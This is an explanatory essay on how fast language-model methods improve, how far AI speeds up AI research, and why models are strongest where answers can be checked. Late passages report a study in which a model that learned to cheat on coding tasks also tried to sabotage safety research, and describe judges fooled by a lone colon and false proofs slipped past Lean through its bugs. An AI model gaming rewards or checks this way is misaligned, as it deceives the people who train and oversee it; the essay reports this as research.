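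Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other estimates that look almost the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about 4 times a year. *Price of Progress*, a study of falling AI prices by Gundlach and colleagues, estimated about 3 times a year.

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the price study measures the cost of running a model rather than training one. It tracks the fall in what users pay for a given level of performance from open models, then subtracts the part due to cheaper hardware. A small model that was trained for a long time can be cheap to run even if it was not cheap to train.

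Estimates of "catch-up" progress are much higher, at 16 to 60 times a year. They measure how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls after a leading model has reached it. Later developers have an advantage because they can train on the first model's answers. Ho, who works at Epoch AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took only 3% of the teacher's training compute. That 33-fold saving is available only to someone who already has the teacher, so it doesn't help a developer trying to build a model better than any that exists.

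Over three years, a gain of 3 times a year compounds to 27 times, and a gain of 60 times a year compounds to 216,000 times, so a forecast can be far off if it uses the rate for the wrong kind of progress.

All of these estimates are very uncertain. Ho, reviewing the literature for Epoch AI, found error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Many estimates rest on only a few models, and one of these was 30,000-fold a year. Ho's own 2024 formula assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this error, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than estimated, and Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho's current best guess, which includes post-training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

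If that guess of 10 times a year is right, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. But the two designs have a lot in common, and it is hard to see where a factor of a million could come from.

### Looking for the 22,000

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the earlier figure of 22,000 by experiment. In tests called ablations, they took a small transformer, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error. The components included the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters), the normalisation that keeps numbers within a workable range, and the way the model represents each token's position. Most of the swaps raised the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and changing the schedule for the size of the parameter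 adjustments made almost no difference.

Together, the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, while multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7. One would expect this gap if several of the changes partly fix the same problem, because each fix leaves less for the next one to improve.

Some improvements were too hard to test this way. Published estimates suggest a factor of about 2 for mixture of experts, at most 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Including them brings the total to about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

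The missing factor could come from changes that are worth more at larger scale. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of up to 29 million. In both families, the part of the prediction error that training can remove fell as a power of compute:

L = a · C^(−α)

Setting the error of the old method equal to that of the new one and solving for the gain gives

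f(C) = k · C^(1 − α_old / α_new)

where k is a constant. If the two exponents are equal, the gain is k at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain keeps growing as developers spend more.

Transformers had a larger exponent than LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At the budgets typical of 2017, the researchers estimated the difference at a factor of about 77. They also compared a modern transformer with a "retro" one that lacked four later improvements. The exponents were nearly identical, so those improvements help a large model by about the same factor as a small one.

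The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a compute budget between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger network. With a hundred times the compute, that meant about 29 times as many parameters and only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow equally, by ten times each for a hundred times the compute. They demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. The two rules agree at the small sizes that Kaplan's team tested but diverge at larger ones, so following the 2020 rule wasted more compute as budgets grew.

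For a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct the gain since 2012 as follows. The factors multiply, so their shares are calculated from their logarithms.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the others | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

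Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, but the full reconstructed gain is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better tokens, many small inventions or an error in the exponents could explain the difference.

### Progress without new ideas

If the reconstruction is right, measured "algorithmic progress" can continue for years without new ideas. The compute behind notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, and that growth alone raises a transformer's advantage over an LSTM by about 63% a year. A mixture-of-experts model's advantage over an ordinary transformer, however, stays constant at a factor of about 2. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which older method is used for comparison.

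The gain from better algorithms also depends on how much computation a developer uses. At 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the whole period may have been only about 20-fold, while Moore's law alone would have made hardware about 32 times better in ten years. A small laboratory therefore got less from a decade of research on algorithms than from buying newer chips, while the largest companies got gains of several thousand-fold. Methods that help more at larger scale are also hard to recognise early, since a small trial may show little benefit.

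All of this rests on a long extrapolation, from LSTM runs that used less than 10¹⁷ operations to budgets 130,000 times as large. Growth of 63% a year implies that the gain rises as compute to the power of about 0.35, so it grows about 62-fold over that range. If the difference between the exponents is a quarter smaller, the gain grows only 22-fold, and if it is a quarter larger, 173-fold. Gundlach and colleagues tried changes of this size and found that the two innovations still made up most of the reconstructed gain, so the innovations' share looks more reliable than the size of the total gain.

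There are other reasons for caution. Nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. Later work found, for example, that the right settings nearly closed the gap between Adam and SGD, a simple optimiser that researchers had long thought much worse for training transformers. Gundlach and colleagues also assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule until Chinchilla replaced it, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did. And their accounting stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

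### The case for data

Scale-dependence doesn't easily explain recent progress. Ho points out that models had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, so the gains can't have come simply from applying more compute to algorithms whose advantage grows with scale. Better data would explain them more easily. Beren Millidge argued for this explanation in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), writing that developers had moved from raw web pages to carefully processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they cared about. Millidge thought that developers largely spent 2022 to 2024 scaling up models and data, and that changes to the algorithms themselves became more important only afterwards.

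The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Han tested the idea in September 2026 in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections ran from OpenWebText, made up of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, to UltraFineWeb, for which a trained filter selected the most useful text. They then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

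Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7, so data contributed about two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the compute savings overlap more than that suggests. Using the newest recipe and the newest data together cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44. The ablations had shown the same kind of shortfall.

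The benchmarks probably overstate the contribution of better data, because they consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in English, and filters can favour text that resembles such questions. Models trained on The Pile, a collection that includes patents, computer code and scientific papers, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, perhaps because little of that material helps with the test. Careful selection may also matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text and would run out of good text and have to repeat it if they trained on nothing else. However, the experiment included no synthetic data, which might have raised the contribution of data.

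Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the models hardly mattered. Its main benefit may have been to make large training runs possible. Many recent changes to architecture keep training stable or make long texts fit in memory, and a small experiment shows almost no benefit from them.

In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach separates the quality of the data from how developers use it. Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model on one benchmark with fewer than 30 billion tokens of newer text, whereas GPT-2 had probably processed about 100 billion. But GPT-2 had gone over the same text many times, and OpenAI might have saved much of that compute by training once on a larger collection of the same quality. Gundlach suspects that quality alone was worth a factor of 2 to 4. He finds data a more convincing explanation for progress on specialised benchmarks such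 as advanced mathematics, and cites Byrnes's point that how much a collection helps a model predict text can differ greatly from how much it helps on a particular test.

### A race anyone can inspect

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants use eight NVIDIA H100 chips and must reach a prediction error of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. The model has 124 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. Every record comes with its code, so outsiders can break the progress down into individual changes, which they can't do for a commercial model.

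Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors to the contest set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. In an April note, METR (2026) classified each record with help from Claude Code. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7 to the improvement, ideas that contributors had adapted a factor of 3.0, and ideas that originated in the contest a factor of 1.6. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adjusting a setting or adopting a new library, accounted for a factor of 21 out of the total 31.

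That leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for deep ideas and breakthroughs. They may matter more outside the contest. For example, one early record introduced Muon, an optimiser that the makers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, have since adopted.

A 31-fold gain in under two years is more than 6 times a year, which seems in line with the high estimates. Only one of the first 20 records rested on an invention that came from the contest itself, and the rest mostly updated a GPT-2-style model with research that others had published since 2019. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026 and gets about 1.6 times a year. Nearly all of the gain came from reducing the number of arithmetic operations. Faster software that performs the same operations contributed a factor of only about 1.1, though the starting code was already well optimised.

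The contest holds the data constant. When Gundlach adds a rough tenfold gain for better data and better use of it, the rate rises to about 2.2 times a year. None of the changes appears to depend strongly on scale, though the gains were slightly larger in smaller models. Some of the tricks probably work only at the contest's scale.

With the conditions of each estimate beside it, the range looks less chaotic:

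| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Recipe only, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.24 |
| Patel and Han | Data only, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.51 |
| Gundlach | Speedrun, data held constant, 2019–2026 | about 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Methods at growing budgets, 2012–2023 | about 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Methods and data together, 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
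| Catch-up estimates | Matching a level already reached | 16–60 |

Better methods for pretraining a small model of fixed size seem to contribute well under a doubling a year. Much of the rest comes from better data, methods that help only at large scale, and copying existing models.

### What prediction error leaves out

The ablations and the speedrun both judge a model by how well it predicts text. The usual summary of this is perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average prediction error:

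perplexity = e^( −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. The speedrun's target of 3.28 corresponds to a perplexity of about 27, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens.

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Jared Kaplan, who wrote the 2020 scaling rules and is now at Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable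 and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The evidence on training supports Kaplan's main point. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems, whether or not it gets better at predicting web pages. In 2025, Ho and Berg estimated that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times the pretraining compute, though these models also cost much more to run. The Qwen team's tests showed that even within pretraining, benchmark scores can rise while the prediction error barely changes.

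The rates in the table describe pretraining, while many of the gains since 2024 have come from outside pretraining. Ho notes that developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to work out a reliable trend.

### How much of the research AI now does

AI systems now do some of the work of finding better methods. In the speedrun, where this work is public, their contributions have been small so far. By April 2026, four speedrun records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged all four to be real but shallow or moderate improvements, though recent human records were not very different. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which no person had noticed.

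In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported on two weeks of work by agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents competed on a separate track that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimiser and a few settings. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours, the best agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry's 2,990.

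Interviews with two leading contributors suggest that each 1% gain in the main contest took people about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that very uncertain rate, the agents had saved about a week of human work.

Figures from inside the companies are more dramatic and harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Assuming that the new lines were as good and as concise as the old ones, Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though colleagues dispute the analysis (Kwa, 2026). Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a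 piece of training code. The improved code ran about 3 times as fast as the original in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. However, this task can be scored automatically, and much research can't be.

METR therefore looked at results as well as effort. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until the end of October 2026, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. They compared how fast Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index grew before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

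*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the investigators confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. If that is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

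Outsiders cannot check the most important step. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the investigators found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The remaining evidence is mainly the index, which is open to doubt. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The finding also covers only well-specified tasks.

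Whether progress shows a lasting acceleration also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old pace, and that the lasting acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

Anthropic was more modest in its August risk report, saying that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). METR, which saw a private version of the report, concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

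If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra supposes that half of the old progress came from more compute and half from better methods, one unit a year each. Doubling the total from two units to four, with compute growing as before, requires three units from methods instead of one. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that progress takes nine times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, and Cotra estimates that researchers would need to be sped up roughly tenfold. Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

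The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If labour matters more than experiments, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the progress in methods takes less than five times the labour. METR reports that AI cannot yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, so a tenfold speed-up, if it exists, still depends on people.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in October, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and investment in the organisation.

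Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Something may have changed in between, or he may have been using "major" loosely, since AI can do much of the work without changing the trend. For now the October report is the better guide to Google because, unlike the interview, it is based on measurements. Anthropic may be further along, but most of the evidence that would settle this is redacted from METR's report.

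## Why are the systems strongest where answers can be checked?

A popular explanation for uneven AI abilities is that models become strong where training data is plentiful and their answers are easy and quick to check. For example, Anthropic can measure how much Claude speeds up a piece of training code by timing the code automatically, but no program can determine which experiment a laboratory should run next.

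Karpathy argued in his 2025 review that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards sharply raises abilities in and around the subjects where developers can use it. A few months earlier, the AI researcher Jason Wei had proposed a "verifier's law," under which the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Wei considers a task easy to verify if people agree on what a good answer is and a machine can check many answers quickly, make few mistakes, and grade more finely than pass or fail.

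If the explanation is right, then of two tasks that are equally hard for people and equally common in the pretraining data, models should be better at the one whose answers are easier to check. The gap should grow as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Within a single job, the parts that a program can score should improve before the rest. The explanation is doubtful if models stay weak at tasks with easy, exact checks, or if they improve just as fast at tasks without such checks.

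Checking answers also helps after training. A proof checker can pick out one correct proof among hundreds of failed attempts, so an impressive result may come as much from this search as from the training.

### Mathematics, the most favourable case

If the explanation is right, mathematics should be among the models' best subjects, and in 2026 it was. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that within days Anthropic had used Claude to cut that proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Shortening a formal proof suits these systems very well because the line count measures progress and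 the proof checker rejects any cut that breaks the argument.

Imitation alone can't explain such results, because nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to imitate. But Kruer argues that they are weak evidence of how well AI can do other kinds of work, in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, a response to an AI result on the equations that describe fluid flow. A theorem's statement fully specifies the job. Mathematicians have scrutinised the famous ones for decades, and translating them into Lean is fairly straightforward. Most work has no such specification, and writing one can take more labour than the job itself. Kruer's example is chip design, where a typical processor project is said to have about three engineers specifying and validating for every one designing.

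Mathematics is also a poor test of the explanation, because AI systems have other advantages in it. It needs little perception, the training data contain a lot of it, and developers have worked on it especially hard. Alpöge also guided Claude for months, so a person supplied some of the judgment. Tasks without an automatic check are a better test of the explanation.

### When people have to do the marking

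METR has found that a single model can be strong on tasks with checkable answers and weaker on open-ended ones. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. On a more open-ended research task, the same model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) called the later Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based mainly on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. It still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

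A single piece of work can pass automatic checks and still fall short in other ways. In March, METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. The tests check whether code works, but maintainers also care whether it is readable and fits the rest of the project. Maintainers also reject some human work, and METR notes that the AI systems might have done better with more guidance or feedback.

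For their November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that people have to mark. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also quotes METR as rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true if an evaluation can clear the bar without being useful, or if the two judgments cover different attempts. METR's own wording is safer to rely on, and it describes a skill that is still weak but has improved.

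In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR seems to have used similar material before, when it tested Opus 5.5 in September on a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated (METR, 2026).

The most detailed test of judgment is to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only scores in which the researchers had strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart.

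That left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are both among the best models on general agent benchmarks, did about as well as chance.

With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from chance and the ranking of the models means little. The human figure is also approximate, because the two scores it compares may come from different people. Agreement was 83% when the same researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the pairs met that condition.

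Part of the models' weakness may be easy to correct. On 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how well each one answered it. The benchmark may also measure first impressions more than considered opinions. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had used very few tokens and could not search the web.

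*TASTE* also shows why developers can't simply train on expert opinion. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. A reward that favours the better of two proposals 53% of the time pushes the model the right way 53 times in 100 and the wrong way 47 times, for a net push of 6. The net push is 54 for a reward that is right 77% of the time, nine times as strong, and 100 for a perfect checker. Averaging out the noise takes more than a hundred times as many judgments at 53% as at 77%.

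Researchers can avoid the disagreement by counting citations instead. *TastyBench* measures research taste by asking models which of two papers will gather citations faster. Leading models did badly, but *TastyBench* also suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of taste. A model trained to predict them might learn what is fashionable rather than what is good.

Models seem to be weaker at work a computer can't mark, not just less tested on it. Naam complains that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark, but models also did worse on the tests of judgment, which people marked. These tests are few and small, so the size of the gap is much less certain than its direction.

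### Weak despite an exact answer

Some results don't fit this explanation. The number of eggs in a picture is very easy to check, yet even the best model failed most of the counting questions in *HumanSightBench*. A program can often check whether an agent has completed a task on a screen, too, but models are much weaker at such tasks than at mathematics or software. In January, METR (2026) noted that time horizons for mathematics and software were similar, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived poorly.

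Performance also varies widely within software. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Inference code is at least partly checkable, since a program can measure how fast it runs and compare its output with that of a slower version known to be correct.

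Besides having a way to check answers, developers evidently have to build training tasks around it, and the model has to succeed at some of those tasks, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. Adding these conditions makes the explanation fit the evidence better but also makes it harder to refute. When a model does badly at a checkable task, a defender of the explanation can reply that nobody trained the model on that task, and outsiders can seldom find out whether that is true.

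### What the training data leave out

Even before a model is trained with rewards, its training data strongly influence what it gets right. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues provided evidence for this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also did better with a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts.

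In 2024 the same group tested OpenAI's o1 on this kind of cipher. It decoded 92% of the likely messages and 47% of the unlikely ones, and needed fewer reasoning tokens for the likely ones. Training on checkable problems had apparently helped with both, but the data still influenced its performance. Both models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) demonstrates the effect in a model whose training data are fully known. In the 15-puzzle, the player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each game as a sentence, with sixteen tokens for the starting board, one token for each tile moved, and a full stop when the puzzle was solved. A solving program produced a million of these sentences from random boards, and a small transformer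 learned to predict the next token.

The transformer solved 2,998 of 3,000 boards it had never seen, nearly always with the exact moves the solving program would have made. It could not have memorised the answers, since more than ten trillion boards are possible. Bhatia then gave it a board one move from being solved. It made a few moves, then failed by trying to slide a tile that was stuck. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. On both boards, it had assigned its first mistake a probability of more than 97%.

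Random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so a million training games would include, on average, about 0.33 that start this close to the solution. Every training game passes through nearly solved boards just before it ends, so the transformer had a million examples of how to finish from such a board after many other moves, but almost none of games that started there.

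People learn easy puzzles before hard ones, but this model failed on easy boards while solving harder ones because its training data lacked easy boards. Even though 15-puzzle solutions can be checked perfectly, this made no difference because Bhatia's training used only imitation. Adding easy boards to the training data would probably fix the problem. For a general-purpose model, however, nobody has a complete list of possible tasks with which to find the gaps in its training data.

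### How gaps in coverage look to a user

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, works out what such gaps mean for people who can't see them. Tasks lie along a line, and the AI system knows the correct answer at scattered points. For a task *x* between two neighbouring known points *a* and *b*, it makes the best estimate it can from the two known answers. The expected squared error is

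σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

This is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. It peaks at 0.5 in a gap of length 2 and at 2 in a gap of length 8. Its average over a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length.

Gans compares the system to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span they are standing on averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the supports are placed at random, the span a walker is standing on is, on average, twice as long as the average span. Similarly, a benchmark that weights every gap equally makes a model look more reliable than its users will find it.

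A model that reliably signalled when it was unsure would be useful even if its average performance were too poor for blind trust, because users could rely on it only when it was sure. Similarly, suppose a bridge's supports are 5 metres apart on average and someone can tolerate spans of up to 6 metres. Without seeing the supports, they should stay off the bridge, because some spans may be too long. If they could see the supports, they could use the short spans and avoid the long ones.

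In Gans's model, doubling the number of supports halves every span, so reliability improves while the unevenness keeps its shape. The explanation from checkable answers implies something less even, because developers add most of their supports where checks are cheap. Suppose they divide each short span into four and leave the long ones alone:

| Bridge | Spans (metres) | Average span | Average under a walker |
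|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 and 8 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Twice the supports everywhere | 1, 1, 4 and 4 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Extra supports in the short spans only | 0.5 (four times) and 8 | 2.0 | 6.5 |

The last bridge has the best average span but is hardly better for the walker than the original. Benchmark scores could similarly rise quickly while users notice much less change. Gans chose the model's assumptions for mathematical convenience and did not fit them to any real system, so the model shows how such a difference could arise but not how large it is.

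### How far skills spread from checkable subjects

The long spans would also shrink if skills learned in mathematics and code carried over to other work. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved in mathematics had improved little elsewhere. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, the gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other subjects, while training the model to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at them.

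This is more encouraging than Kruer's view that models generalise well only to tasks very close to those they have trained on. METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations also rose within a year, although no program can mark such designs. Transfer or training on expert feedback could explain the rise, but developers don't publish enough to tell which it was.

Bad habits can also spread. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks in training also misbehaved in other settings, and even tried to sabotage safety research. Exact checks therefore have to be sound, but Kruer points out that language models have got false proofs past even the proof checker Lean through bugs in it. Using several independent checkers on the Riemann proof makes such an error very unlikely there.

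### Rewards from rubrics and model judges

Where no exact check exists, developers can have another model do the marking. A rubric makes its job easier by dividing a good answer into separate points. The judge decides whether the answer meets each point, and the reward is the share of the available weight that the answer earns:

R = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of a point, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give a weight of 5 to advising an emergency call, 2 to asking about breathlessness and 1 to using plain language. An answer that gives the advice in plain language but doesn't ask about breathlessness scores 6/8, or 0.75.

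Anisha Gunjal and colleagues tested the method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). On a benchmark of medical conversations, a model trained with their best version scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with a judge that gave each answer a single overall mark. However, the benchmark also used rubrics, so the training and the test rewarded the same kind of answer.

Rubrics are easy to game because they reward only what is on the list. A model can mention every point and still give a confusing answer, or add dangerous advice that no point forbids. Judges without rubrics can make cruder mistakes. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that judges comparing answers with a correct solution often accepted a response that was just a colon or the words "Thought process:". Training the judge on examples of these tricks greatly reduced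 the problem, but a model trained against that judge may still learn others.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how this search plays out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained language models against an imperfect judge and tracked quality with a second, larger judge that stood in for the truth. The imperfect judge's scores kept rising. True quality rose and then fell, and its change from the start followed the formula

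Q(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where *d* measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β are constants for a given judge. Quality peaks when ln d = α/β − 1 and is back at its starting level when ln d = α/β. If the formula holds that far, a model that moves *e* times as far as the peak, or about 2.7 times, has lost everything it gained. Larger judges allowed more improvement before the decline. Developers can therefore train profitably against a model judge, but they have to stop sooner than they would with a sound proof checker, or keep improving the judge.

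Another option is to tie a judgment to an outcome that can be measured. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose experiments. At least two human experts attempt each task with the same computing budget and time limit. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code for them, so programming skill should matter little. The 24 experts first spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. This setup could in principle supply rewards for training as well as scores, but each reward would require a series of experiments, while a program can check a math answer in a fraction of a second.

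## Which failures come from the architecture?

Training explains many of the weaknesses, but some come from the design of the models. Nearly all current models read text as tokens, send each token through a fixed number of layers, rely at least partly on attention to find information in long texts, and keep the same parameters once training ends. Each of these choices makes certain tasks harder. The fixed number of layers is the only one that has led to a proof that some tasks are out of reach, and the proof covers only models that answer without writing out steps or running code. Researchers have observed the other difficulties but have not proved them unavoidable, and better training can reduce them.

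### Letters inside tokens

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that builds a vocabulary of frequent chunks of text. Suppose it splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". The model receives one number for each chunk, and the numbers don't indicate the letters. To count the r's, the model must have learned in training that "st" contains none, "raw" one and "berry" two, and must then add these counts to get three.

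A model can count the r's in "strawberry" more reliably if it first spells the word out as s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y. Each letter then usually has its own token, so the model can find the r's in third, eighth and ninth place. A model with tools can also count them with a line of code.

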